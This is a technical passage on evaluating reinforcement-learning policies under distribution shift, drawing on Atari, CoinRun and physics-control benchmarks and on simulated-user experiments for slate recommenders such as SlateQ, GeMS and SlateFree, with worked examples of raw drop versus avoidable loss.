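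They then introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each time step of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN scored 687. This still wasn't a frozen-policy test, because the players trained with sticky actions before being scored with them. The Brute's low score shows that it can't learn well in an unpredictable game.

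Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that are closer to a change between training and testing. Players that had memorised the deterministic games did much worse when the researchers added mild randomness. Players trained with some randomness held up better but scored lower in the deterministic games.

Simulated users usually draw their responses at random, so a recommender gains little by memorising a session. It can still learn to depend on anything that stays the same across sessions, including the rule users follow when choosing.

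### The same player in a different mode

Many Atari games came with several modes, which changed things like enemy speed or what the player could see. Machado and colleagues added these modes to the Arcade Learning Environment but didn't report results for them. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used them in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) for a test with the same design as RecSim's. They trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, froze the policy, and ran it for 100 episodes in each of nine altered versions. For comparison, they trained DQN from scratch on each altered version for 50 million frames.

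Their scores are enough to calculate the raw drop and the avoidable loss for every version. All scores are averages over five training runs.

| Altered game | Matched | Transferred | Retrained | Raw drop | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 31.2 | 4.6 |
| Freeway, same with harsher collisions | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 | −0.1 |
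| Hero, starting at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 8,952 | 1,343 |
| Hero, starting at level 10 | 9,034 | 34 | 326 | 9,001 | 292 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 29.1 | 24.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 | 440 | 495 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 | 558 | 558 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 | 520 | 339 |

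In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When some cars changed speed, the frozen player's score halved, but a retrained player did almost as well as the original had on the default mode, so about 90% of the raw drop was avoidable. In Hero, where the player explores a series of mazes, about 85% of the drop at level 5 remained after retraining. Those levels were harder for DQN, at least with this much training. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the retrained player beat the original player's score on the default mode, so the avoidable loss was larger than the raw drop.

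In the Freeway version with harsher collisions, the retrained player scored 0.0 because DQN learned nothing useful in 50 million frames. A player that repeated the best single action throughout scored 4.2, so the apparent lack of avoidable loss in this version is misleading.

Farebrother and colleagues got a much higher score by first training a network on the default mode with regularisation, which here means penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. After another 50 million frames on the altered version, this network scored 25.4. Measured against that score, 25.3 points of the 31.3-point drop were avoidable. This network had twice as much training in total, but one trained from scratch for 100 million frames scored only 2.5. In a recommender test, a retrained return that barely beats a random policy should also be suspect.

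They also tested the frozen policy at regular points during training. In two of the altered Freeway versions, its score rose and then fell, while its score on the default mode kept improving. The policy seems to have learned things early in training that were useful in every version, and later to have become more closely fitted to the default traffic. A researcher who watched only the matched return would have no reason to stop training earlier.

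### New levels from the same generator

The number of training environments can matter as much as how different the test environments are. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. The player runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, avoiding obstacles. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want.

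Cobbe and colleagues trained players on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply, giving every player the same amount of training. They then froze the players and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small neural network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
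|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network solved nearly all of its 100 training levels but only two thirds of the new ones, a drop of 32.7 points. A player trained on unlimited levels solved 90.0% of the new levels, so 23.3 points of the drop were avoidable. The other 9.4 points probably arose because the network could memorise 100 levels, which made them easier than the full range. They don't mean that the new levels were harder, since both sets came from the same generator.

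No fixed number of training environments is always enough. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network had almost closed the gap, while the small one still had a gap of 12 points. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of nearly 12 points even with 16,000 training mazes, and it disappeared only at around 128,000. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that tasks built from natural images needed a different number of training environments from purely simulated ones. A count from one simulator is therefore a poor guide to another simulator and a worse guide to the real world.

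For recommenders, a simulated user corresponds to a CoinRun level. RecSim draws new users for each session, which is like training on unlimited levels. A simulator that replays a few hundred users fitted to real data is closer to training on 100 levels, and the policy may be able to memorise so few users.

New levels from the same generator share whatever the generator never varies. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right end, so a player that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles does as well as one that has learned to look for the coin. Testing on more of these levels won't distinguish the two. In the same way, a million simulated users with one choice model all choose by the same rule, so a policy can do well on all of them while depending completely on that rule.

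### Inside and outside the training range

When a numerical setting of the environment varies, the test can use values inside the range seen in training, which Packer and colleagues call interpolation, or outside it, which they call extrapolation. They made the physical constants of six simulated control tasks adjustable and built three versions of each task. In one task, for example, the player has to keep a pendulum upright. The fixed version gives the pendulum a length and mass of 1. The random version draws each of these between 0.75 and 1.25 for every episode. The extreme version draws them from outside that range, between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5.

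They trained players on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on all three. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the fixed version. They measured interpolation by training and testing on the random version, where PPO succeeded in 71% of episodes. They measured extrapolation as the geometric mean of the success rates in three cases, which was 48%. Two of the cases trained on the fixed version and tested on each of the others, and the third trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the corresponding figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

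The size of these drops depends partly on the test ranges, which the researchers chose by hand so that a player trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. Some combinations are harder for any player, such as a very long, light pole when the task is to balance a pole on a cart. Packer and colleagues also trained players on the extreme version, which gives a retrained return, but their extrapolation score doesn't use it, so the score mixes avoidable loss with added difficulty.

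In recommender tests, whether a change counts as interpolation depends on the range of users in training. In Ie, Jain and colleagues' formula for falling attention, a user looks at place j with probability β₀β^j. If β₀ and β are both 1, the user looks at every place, and the formula becomes the conditional choice model. The comparing users are therefore at one end of the range of falling attention. A policy trained only on them has to extrapolate when tested on users with β = 0.65. If β had varied between 0.5 and 1 during training, those users would have been well inside the training range.

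A single policy trained on a wider range of users may have to compromise between different kinds of user unless it can tell them apart from their clicks. Packer and colleagues make a similar point about policies designed to be robust, which may do worse in many environments to avoid failing in a few. However, they sometimes found that players trained on the random version did better on the fixed version than players trained only on the fixed version. They also tested two methods designed to improve generalisation, which mostly did worse than ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments. One of them, combined with PPO and a simple network, raised the extrapolation score from 48% to 59%.

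### Games that became easier

If a player scores lower on a harder game, it may have learned the wrong thing, or the game may be too hard. Making the game easier instead removes much of this ambiguity. If a player retrained on the altered game would score at least as well as the original player did on the old one, the whole raw drop in score is avoidable.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this idea in HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games. They made most of the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs, and most are meant to make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still, so the chicken can walk straight across.

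In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that trained players used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the player. This makes no difference to a player who watches the ball, but it removes the cue the trained players relied on.

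The researchers tested several kinds of trained agents on 32 variations of 17 games (30 according to another passage in the paper). The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and didn't learn during the test. Every kind performed worse across the whole set than on the original games, though not on every variation. Agents that use decision trees and receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that uses a more complex network than the others, still beat the expert human benchmark on average.

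To check whether the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues asked people to play 15 of them, with one variation per game. People's scores rose on 13 games and fell on the other two. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents did even worse.

This is strong evidence that the trained players depended on details of the original games, but it probably exaggerates how often such failures happen, because the researchers picked the 15 variations partly for being ones where most of the trained players did worse. The comparison with people is also uneven because participants could keep learning throughout. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation, so some of their improvement may come from practice. A game that is easier for people also isn't always easier for a learning algorithm.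 Retraining the players on the altered games would check this more directly.

A recommender can learn a similar shortcut. If users in training compare every item on a slate, an item they don't click is probably one they like less. A policy could learn from them to treat every unclicked item as disliked. If its new users pay less attention to items lower on the slate, they may not have seen some of the items they didn't click, and the policy could stop recommending topics they enjoy.

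### Tuning on the test set

Bellemare and colleagues wanted researchers to use the test games only once, ideally with no changes to the method afterwards. Machado and colleagues report that later work didn't apply the split between training and test games consistently. Some researchers chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and some tuned them separately for each game.

Reusing a test set makes results look better than they are, even if no setting is better than another. In the two-clip example from the previous section, suppose a researcher tries ten settings that all produce the same policy, which shows cooking with news, and tests each one on 10,600 users with falling attention. By chance, the best of the ten results will on average be about 0.007 above the true return, which is more than half of the avoidable loss of 0.0125 that the test is meant to detect. Testing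 the chosen setting on a fresh sample of users would remove this error.

The other problem is that some settings really do suit the test users but not other kinds of user, and a fresh sample from the same user model wouldn't fix that. The regularisation experiment by Farebrother and colleagues illustrates the risk. They searched for settings on Freeway that balanced training and evaluation performance. They evaluated players on the altered versions of the game, so these versions had probably already influenced the choice of settings. Before any further training on the altered games, regularisation improved the player's score on all three altered versions of Freeway. In the other three games, it raised the score on four versions and lowered it on two, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

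*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that choosing algorithms by their performance on the training environments leads to the wrong choice for new environments. A recommender researcher therefore needs three groups of user models: one to train the policy, one to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and one kept unused until the final test.

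The final group should also contain more than one user model. Testing on 5,000 users who share a choice model gives a precise estimate of the policy's return on that kind of user, but it tests only one changed choice model. Adding more of the same users wouldn't show whether the policy would cope with a different one.

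## Experiments that change how users choose

When the RecSim paper proposes testing recommenders on changed users, it cites an experiment by Ie, Jain and colleagues. They developed SlateQ, a method for training recommenders to plan over a whole session, which assumes that users choose from a slate according to a certain formula. They then tested it on simulated users who don't follow that formula. The policies that planned ahead still beat the myopic one, but the policy that relied most on the formula lost half of its lead over random recommendations.

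### How SlateQ values a slate

A catalogue of 1,000 items has about 166 million possible slates of three, so a recommender can't learn the value of each slate by trying them all. SlateQ instead learns a value for each item. The item value Q̄(s, i) is the total reward from now until the end of the session if a user in state s takes item i. A slate's value is the average of its items' values, weighted by the probability that the user takes each one, as in the derivation of the bound on the raw drop. The researcher has to supply these probabilities, and in this experiment they come from the conditional choice model.

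This way of valuing slates assumes, as the bound did, that the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item taken. That would be false if a thumbnail the user skipped still made them curious about its topic. The method also assumes that the user takes at most one item from each slate, which Ie, Jain and colleagues consider reasonable for YouTube, where a user who returns to the slate for a second video makes a new choice in a new state.

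The recommender learns the item values from experience. Suppose that a user in state s takes item i, which brings a reward r and moves the user to state s′. The recommender then nudges its estimate of Q̄(s, i) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\sum_{j\in A'}P(j\mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j),$$

where A′ is the next slate and the discount factor γ is 1. Two standard algorithms differ in which slate they use for A′. SARSA uses the slate that the recommender actually showed next, so it learns what items are worth under the policy that was running at the time. Q-learning uses the slate with the highest estimated value, so it learns what items are worth if every later slate is the best one available.

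Ie, Jain and colleagues tried three ways of finding a good slate:

- Top-k multiplies each item's score v by its value Q̄ and takes the k items with the highest products.
- Greedy selection adds one item at a time and recalculates the value of the slate after each addition.
- Optimal selection finds the best slate exactly. The slate's value is a fraction with the chosen items' scores in the denominator, but a change of variables turns the problem into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

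Top-k does not account for the clicks that an appealing item takes from the rest of the slate. In the two-clip example, it mistakenly shows football with cooking, as the greedy policy does. Jain and colleagues also construct a case in which top-k falls short of the best slate by an arbitrarily large factor.

Learning values for items worked better than learning values for slates, even in a small simulation with 20 topics and 1,140 possible combinations of three. SARSA with item values returned 170.7 per session. Q-learning with a separate value for each combination returned 164.2, compared with 160.6 for random slates, and took about six times as long to train as SARSA.

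### Where the assumed choice model matters

SlateQ can use the choice model to value the next slate during training, to select that slate, and to build slates for users after training (serving). For the last two uses, top-k selection needs only the scores, which measure how much the user likes each item. Optimal selection needs the full formula, including how the items compete for the user's choice.

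| Policy | Valuing the next slate in training | Selecting the next slate in training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, top-k serving | not needed | not needed | scores only |
| SARSA, top-k serving | full formula | uses the slate shown | scores only |
| Q-learning, top-k training and serving | full formula | scores only | scores only |
| Q-learning, optimal training, top-k serving | full formula | full formula | scores only |
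| Q-learning, optimal training and serving | full formula | full formula | full formula |

A wrong formula can therefore distort SARSA's training as well as Q-learning's. Suppose the next slate has a football clip worth 20 on top and a cooking clip worth 28 below, and that choosing nothing is worth 16. Users who compare the options choose football, cooking and nothing with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the slate is worth 21. If attention is instead multiplied by 0.65 from one place to the next, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1625 and 0.3375, and the slate is worth 19.95. If SARSA used the first formula for users whose attention falls this way, its training target would be about one point too high, even though SARSA never searches for the best slate.

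### The simulated world

The environment described in the first section has 20 topics, slates of three from ten candidates, and a time budget of 200 units. Planning is worthwhile there because topics differ in quality. Fourteen topics have average qualities spread evenly between −3 and 0, and the other six between 0 and 3. An average item from the worst topic uses about 7.2 units of time, while one from the best topic uses about 0.8.

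A myopic policy gains nothing by steering users towards better topics, because every item has the same length and clicks on good and bad items count equally. Long-sighted policies must balance what the user wants to click now against how much time the item will use up and how it will shift their interests.

Each policy trained for 300,000 steps and then served 5,000 simulated users. In the changed version, users inspect the slate from the top, with attention falling by a factor of 0.65 per place, but the policies still use the formula for users who compare items. The paper doesn't make clear whether users already behaved this way during training. If they did, the policies trained on the same kind of users they later served but used a formula that didn't fit them, so the experiment tests a mistaken assumption in the method more than a frozen policy on unfamiliar users.

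### Gains over random slates

The table shows the average return per session for both kinds of user, and how far each policy beat random slates.

| Policy | Return, comparing users | Gain over random | Return, falling attention | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | | 159.9 | |
| Myopic, top-k serving | 166.3 | 7.1 | 163.6 | 3.7 |
| SARSA, top-k serving | 168.4 | 9.2 | 166.8 | 6.9 |
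| Q-learning, top-k training and serving | 168.4 | 9.2 | 166.5 | 6.6 |
| Q-learning, optimal training, top-k serving | 169.0 | 9.8 | 167.5 | 7.6 |
| Q-learning, optimal training and serving | 174.6 | 15.4 | 167.6 | 7.7 |

Ie, Jain and colleagues conclude that SlateQ is relatively robust because its policies still beat the myopic one. The three long-sighted policies with top-k serving increased their lead over the myopic policy from 2.1–2.7 points to 2.9–3.9. But the optimally served policy's lead over the myopic policy fell from 8.3 points to 4.0, and its lead over the policy with the same training but top-k serving fell from 5.6 to 0.1. A team that chose optimal serving based on the first experiment would have gained almost nothing from it with the second group of users.

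The random policy's return rose by 0.7 points, which is puzzling because it should have dropped by at least 7. On a randomly ordered slate of three, the average chance that a user inspects an item is (1 + 0.65 + 0.4225)/3, or 0.69, so falling attention should remove 31% of the clicks. Every slate without a click also wastes half a unit of time, and the items that users took were of about the same quality in both experiments.

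One possible reason is that the paper describes the changed users in two ways. In one passage, a user who inspects an item chooses it with the probability given by the conditional choice model. In another, the probability is proportional to the user's interest in the topic. If the simulation followed the second description, the new users may have been more likely to click as well as less attentive, and the drops in the table wouldn't measure the effect of falling attention alone.

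### Does Q-learning suffer more than SARSA?

SARSA scored 0.3 points more than Q-learning with top-k training on the changed users. Ie, Jain and colleagues say that this reverses the ranking of the two methods. They attribute the reversal to Q-learning using the incorrect choice model to optimise during training, while SARSA uses the model only in serving. They suggest that SARSA may be more robust in some settings.

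Both methods had returned 168.4 on comparing users, so their order did not really reverse. The 0.3 difference is also small. With 5,000 independent users per policy, it is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of returns between users is below about 7.7. The paper reports no standard deviations, but a rough calculation suggests a higher figure. If each item adds its 4 units of length to the return, a typical session has about 40 items. If topics are also equally common, differences in quality between topics alone would give returns a standard deviation of about 9. Users who keep going back to the same few topics would increase it further.

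Training also adds variation. SARSA's gain over random was 9.2 in the main experiment and 10.1 in the comparison with whole-slate Q-learning, which used the same numbers of topics, candidates and places on the slate. This gap of 0.9 gives some idea of how much results can differ between experiments, and it is three times the difference that the explanation is meant to account for.

The explanation also conflicts with two other facts. The paper's equations show that SARSA's target contains the choice formula too. And if optimising with the wrong formula during training caused the loss, Q-learning should have lost more with optimal training than with top-k training. With top-k serving, Q-learning lost 1.5 points between the two groups of users after optimal training and 1.9 after top-k training, while SARSA lost 1.6. These differences are also too small to support a ranking, but they don't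 suggest that optimising in training was harmful.

A better test would run SARSA with a target that uses the user's actual next choice instead of an average based on the choice formula, an option Ie, Jain and colleagues mention. This version wouldn't need the formula in training. If it did clearly better than ordinary SARSA on the changed users over several training runs, the wrong formula would be the likely cause of the difference.

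### Why optimal serving lost its lead

The large loss occurred in serving. Both policies with optimal training learned their item values in the same way, but only the one that also used the full formula to build slates for users lost 7 points. This could have happened in at least two ways.

Optimal serving may have picked the wrong items because it selects the best set for users who compare every item on the slate. This can mean leaving out a popular item so that it doesn't draw clicks away from better ones. If users look mostly at the top of the slate, items further down compete less for their attention, and leaving out the popular item may not be worthwhile.

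The items in the optimal slate may also have been shown in a poor order. Order doesn't matter for users who compare the items, so the optimal slate is an unordered set, and the paper doesn't specify how the simulation arranged it for users who read from the top. Top-k produces a ranked list as a by-product. In the two-clip example, the loss from showing football and cooking in the wrong order was 0.0525, about four times the loss from choosing cooking and news instead of football and cooking.

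Sorting the optimal slates by the top-k products and running the test again would separate the two explanations. If the 5.6-point lead returned, the order of the items would explain its loss, and the fix would be trivial. Results for greedy serving would also have helped, because it accounts for competition between items and adds them in a definite order, but Ie et al. didn't report them for the changed users. With users who compare items, Q-learning with optimal training returned 173.8 under greedy serving, close to the 174.6 under optimal serving.

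### The missing control

None of the policies assumed falling attention, so there is no return from a retrained policy to compare theirs with. The optimally served policy lost 7 points, but the avoidable part of that loss could be close to zero. It could also be more than 7 points, since even good training doesn't guarantee the best policy.

The control would have been easy to add, because SlateQ works with any choice model that meets its two assumptions. Ie, Jain and colleagues note that switching to the cascade model would only require changing how slates are selected. They argue that if taking an item is worth at least as much as taking nothing, top-k selection is suitable for that model, though not always optimal.

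An engineer who learns how users really choose can correct SlateQ's choice formula in serving without retraining the item values, because SlateQ stores the two separately. In the two-clip example, where the session ends after one choice, this recovers the whole avoidable loss of 0.0125. In a longer session it recovers only part of the loss, because each item value depends on the user's later choices, which the recommender estimated with the old formula. A test could report the return on the changed users with the old formula, with the formula corrected in serving, and after full retraining.

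### Retraining without a frozen policy

Other researchers have compared slate methods under several choice models, but trained each policy on the users it would face. *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator with 1,000 items, slates of ten and sessions of 100 slates. Users can click several items on a slate, and the return is the total number of clicks. Users get bored with a topic if they click on it too often, so policies have to vary their recommendations.

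The probability of a click is the item's attractiveness multiplied by the chance that the user looks at its place on the slate. The simulator has three versions of this rule. For top-down users, each place gets 0.85 times the attention of the place above it. Mixed users average this pattern with its mirror image, so they pay the most attention to the two ends. The third group looks at slates as mixed users do, but finds items only a third as attractive if more than four of the ten share a main topic.

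Deffayet and colleagues tested their own method, GeMS. It first trains a neural network on logged slates to compress each slate into a short list of numbers. The policy then outputs such a list, and the network expands it into a slate. The table compares GeMS with SlateQ and two reference policies in the simulations where items concentrate on few topics. The informed reference policy uses the simulator's descriptions of the items, which no real recommender would have. The figures are average clicks per session, over ten training runs for the methods that learn.

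| Method | Top-down | Mixed | Mixed with diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.8 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| SlateQ | 206.5 | 202.7 | 119.0 |
| GeMS | 305.3 | 242.6 | 254.1 |
| Informed reference | 429.0 | 384.1 | 386.3 |

SlateQ lost 41% of its clicks when the diversity penalty was added, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 clicks either way. The informed reference and GeMS had no measurable loss, so the penalty didn't make users harder to serve for every method. SlateQ's clicks fell even though it was trained on the kind of users it was evaluated on and had access to the items' true attractiveness and the true click model.

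Deffayet and colleagues suggest that SlateQ's assumption of one click per slate and its approximate way of building slates may be responsible. They used the version of SlateQ with top-k training and serving, which scores each item separately, so the scores can't reflect that a fifth item on the same topic would spoil the slate.

Every figure in the table is a retrained return, not a transferred one, because nobody froze a policy from one simulation and ran it in another. But the results suggest that comparing SlateQ only with a retrained version of itself could understate the avoidable loss. Suppose a SlateQ policy trained on mixed users and then frozen got 115 clicks from users with the diversity penalty. Retraining would raise this to 119, so the measured avoidable loss would be only 4 clicks, although GeMS would get 254 from the same users.

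The experiment also tests the training method, as the held-out Atari games do, because Deffayet and colleagues chose the settings specific to GeMS on the top-down simulation in the table and reused them elsewhere. Among methods without inside information, GeMS led the runner-up by 51 clicks on that simulation, but by only 9 and 5 in the other two columns, where the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Its lead was larger than in those two columns, at 50, 46 and 18 clicks, in three further simulations with items that spread over more topics.

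### Learning without a choice formula

*SlateFree* (Giovanidis, 2022) avoids the risk of an incorrect model of user choice by not using one, so it doesn't need the probability that a user takes one item rather than another. After each step, it updates the values of all the items on the slate, whichever one the user took. An item's value then reflects how sessions went when it was on the slate, and the recommender shows the items with the best values.

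Giovanidis tested this on three types of simulated user. The first picks at random from the recommendations with probability 0.75 and otherwise from the whole catalogue. The second does the same but never picks certain items. The third considers the slate only if it contains at least one item from a required set. This last rule differs sharply from the conditional choice model because one item on the slate determines whether the user considers the others.

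With 10 items and slates of four, SlateFree and SlateQ both reached the best possible policy for all three types, and SlateFree did so faster. With 100 items and slates of ten, SlateFree solved all three within about 500,000 sessions, while SlateQ had solved none after a million but was still improving. The difference seems to be mostly speed, since SlateQ updates only one item per slate and SlateFree updates ten.

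Another test penalized the recommender whenever the user rejected the whole slate. SlateFree reached the best policy, but SlateQ didn't. SlateQ's way of valuing slates can't account for a penalty that depends on the slate as a whole, so its failure this time is more likely due to a broken assumption than to slow learning.

Both methods were trained and tested on the same type of user, so these results don't show how a frozen policy would do with another type. There is little reason to expect SlateFree to do better in such a test. Its item values combine the training users' way of choosing with everything else it learned, so that behavior can't be corrected separately. Giovanidis shows that these values also depend on which other items the policy tends to put on the slate. If users change, an engineer has to retrain SlateFree, whereas with SlateQ the engineer can correct the choice formula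 during serving.

The choice model can also be fitted to real clicks, but the fit depends on which items the researcher assumes users considered. *Dynamic Slate Recommendation with Gated Recurrent Units and Thompson Sampling* (2021) compares the assumption that users choose from the whole catalogue with the assumption that they choose only from the slate. The paper calls the whole-catalogue assumption unrealistic and finds that a model fitted under it confuses what users like with what the old recommender tended to show. Simulated users based on that model would have tastes that reflect the old recommender, and a policy trained on them could seem to work best when it imitates that recommender.

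### When a wrong choice model does no harm

Some changes in how users choose make no difference to the best policy. If every click is worth the same, users who compare the items on a slate click most often when it holds the k most appealing items, in any order. *From Ranked Lists to Carousels* (Rahdari, Kveton and Brusilovsky, 2023) shows that the same items are best under the standard cascade model, again in any order. If users may give up after each item that doesn't appeal to them, the best slate has the same items in descending order of appeal, however likely users are to give up.

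A policy that shows the most appealing items in descending order is therefore optimal for all of these users, even though it may get far fewer clicks from the impatient ones. Page layout can also change the number of clicks. Rahdari and colleagues compare a single long list with a carousel interface, which groups items into labelled rows and lets users skip rows that don't interest them. Under their approximation for many items with the same low chance of being clicked, and with a 10% chance that the user gives up at each step, 20 items in five rows of four get about 60% more clicks than the same 20 in one list.

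The exponential cascade of Ie, Jain and colleagues is an exception. It multiplies attention by the item's probability under the conditional choice model, so an item the user never looks at can still reduce the chance of a click on the one above it. Suppose choosing nothing scores 1 and both items on a slate score 4. Users with falling attention click with probability 0.733. If an item with score 1 replaces the second one, the probability rises to 0.775. A policy that did well on these users by putting low-scoring items at the bottom would be exploiting a quirk of the formula.

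The choice model matters more when some clicks are worth more than others, which is the situation long-sighted policies are meant to handle. For example, a user might accept a football clip with probability 0.4 and a cooking clip with probability 0.2, where a football click is worth 0.7 and a cooking click is worth 1. If users always look at the second clip after rejecting the first, cooking should go on top (expected value 0.424, compared with 0.400 for football on top). If they give up with probability 0.3 after rejecting a clip, football should go on top (0.364 compared with 0.357).

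Near-duplicates can cause a much larger loss than poor ordering. The conditional choice model treats every item as a separate option, so it predicts that a second clip of the same dish will attract as many extra clicks as a clip about something else. In the two-clip example, suppose the news clip is replaced by another cooking clip, and users treat the two cooking clips as a single option with score 1. Showing both cooking clips then returns 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.667, while showing football with one cooking clip still returns 0.65. The avoidable loss is 0.15, which is 12 times the loss from falling attention.

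Ie, Jain and colleagues point out that retailers face the same problem when they decide which products to stock, because customers choose by appeal and retailers care about profit. Two nearly identical jars of coffee mostly take sales from each other. A recommender test that changes only how far users read down the slate would miss errors that come from ignoring this competition, so it should also include users who treat similar items as substitutes.

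## Experiments that change who the users are and how their interests move

Suppose a frozen policy gets an average of 10 clicks per session from football fans and 4 from cooks. If 80% of users are football fans, it averages 8.8 clicks. If only 20% are, it averages 5.2. We can calculate this without running a new simulation because the policy treats each kind of user as before and only their shares have changed.

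### Different mixes of the same users

If the user distribution consists of types k with shares w, the average return of a frozen policy π is

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi),$$

where J_k is its average return from users of type k. A tester who reports the return for each type has therefore covered every possible mix of those types. The worst mix consists entirely of the type with the lowest return, since an average can't be lower than its smallest part.

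The formula works for returns per session, but not for click rates. Suppose football fans click 10 times in a session of 50 slates and cooks click 4 times in a session of 10. When the share of cooks rises from 20% to 80%, clicks per session fall from 8.8 to 5.2, but the share of slates that get a click rises from 21% to 29%, because cooks have shorter sessions but click on more of the slates they see. To predict a click rate, the tester has to reweight clicks and slates separately, then divide clicks by slates.

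Reweighting gives the transferred return, but measuring the avoidable loss still requires training a second policy. A policy trained on the mix with 80% cooks might return 7 from football fans and 8 from cooks, for an average of 7.8 on that mix. Then 2.6 of the raw drop of 3.6 would be avoidable. The second policy would average only 7.2 on the original mix, so it isn't better in general.

Rare user types need more simulated users than a sample from the original mix would include. A test with 5,000 users drawn from that mix contains about 1,000 cooks, and any error in their average has four times the effect on the overall average once their share rises from 20% to 80%. Simulating 2,500 users of each type would cut the standard error for cooks by more than a third without increasing the total number of users.

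Many simulators have no distinct user types. In the SlateQ environment, for example, a user's interest in each topic is a continuous number. A tester can group similar users, but the mix within a group may change too. A tester can also weight each simulated session by how much more often the new distribution would produce that user than the old one. As with inverse propensity scoring, some weights can be very large.

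The tester needs new runs when the population includes a user type that was never simulated, because reweighting earlier results cannot predict the return from that type. The tester also needs new runs when the policy keeps learning across users. For example, if the recommender updates from everyone's clicks, a larger share of cooks changes what it shows football fans, so the return from football fans depends on the mix of users.

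### Training for an unknown mix

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a policy for the worst user distribution in a chosen range, rather than for a single expected distribution. If any mix of football fans and cooks is possible, the first policy's worst average is 4 and the second's is 7, so the second is the robust choice. If cooks make up between 20% and 40% of users, the worst averages are 7.6 and 7.2, so the first is the robust choice. The result therefore depends heavily on the range, which the researcher usually has to choose without knowing how users will change.

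Some users respond little to any recommendation. Suppose a third type of user clicks once per session whatever the policy recommends. If a mix can consist entirely of such users, every policy has a worst-case average of 1 click per session, so the robust objective scores all policies the same.

Comparing avoidable losses solves this problem. Suppose the most clicks any policy can get is 10 from football fans and 8 from cooks. The first policy then loses at most 4 clicks (on cooks) and the second at most 3 (on football fans), so the second has the smaller maximum loss. Neither loses any clicks on the third type, so users whom no policy can serve better no longer affect the choice.

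### Users built to expose a problem

A tester can also invent user types that may be rare or absent among real users. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) do this to study whether recommenders push people towards popular items. One type always picks the top item, another picks from the slate at random, and a third picks higher-ranked items more often. A fourth type prefers or avoids items with some attribute, such as popularity, and the strength of that preference can be adjusted.

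The recommender's parameters stay fixed during these simulations, but it updates its description of each user after every interaction. Yao and colleagues point out that commercial systems rarely update their parameters after every click, so this setup is fairly close to how they run.

They argue that test users don't need to be realistic. A user with no preferences who always takes the top item shows where the recommender leads people who follow it. Users with unusual tastes can reveal harm that an average would hide. Their example is a food recommender that encourages a few susceptible people to skip meals for dessert.

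It is best to report results for invented user types separately, because nobody knows what share of real users they represent. These test users also respond only to the current slate, so their tastes never change. Testing the effect of changing tastes requires a transition model.

### Weak and strong topic preferences

In RecSim's case study on hidden interests, described in the first section, users care more about an item's topic than its quality. Ie and colleagues also simulate users with weaker topic preferences, for whom topic and quality matter about equally. In both populations, interests stay fixed and the recommender shows one item at a time.

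The full results include two versions of Q-learning. TabularQ stores a separate value for each combination of observations and action, while FullSlateQ estimates these values with a neural network.

| Method | Click rate, weak preferences | Click rate, strong preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy, for the average user | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| TabularQ | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| FullSlateQ | 9.64% | 23.28% |
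| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

TabularQ is worse than the greedy rule on users with weak preferences and better on users with strong ones. The other methods stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. UCB1, which tries different topics to find out what a user likes, leads the greedy rule by 0.17 points with weak preferences and by 7.61 with strong ones.

The paper gives no margins of error, and the gap of 0.17 points could easily be noise. Even if every recommendation were independent, each method would need about 240,000 recommendations for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Clicks by the same user are correlated, so the real number is higher.

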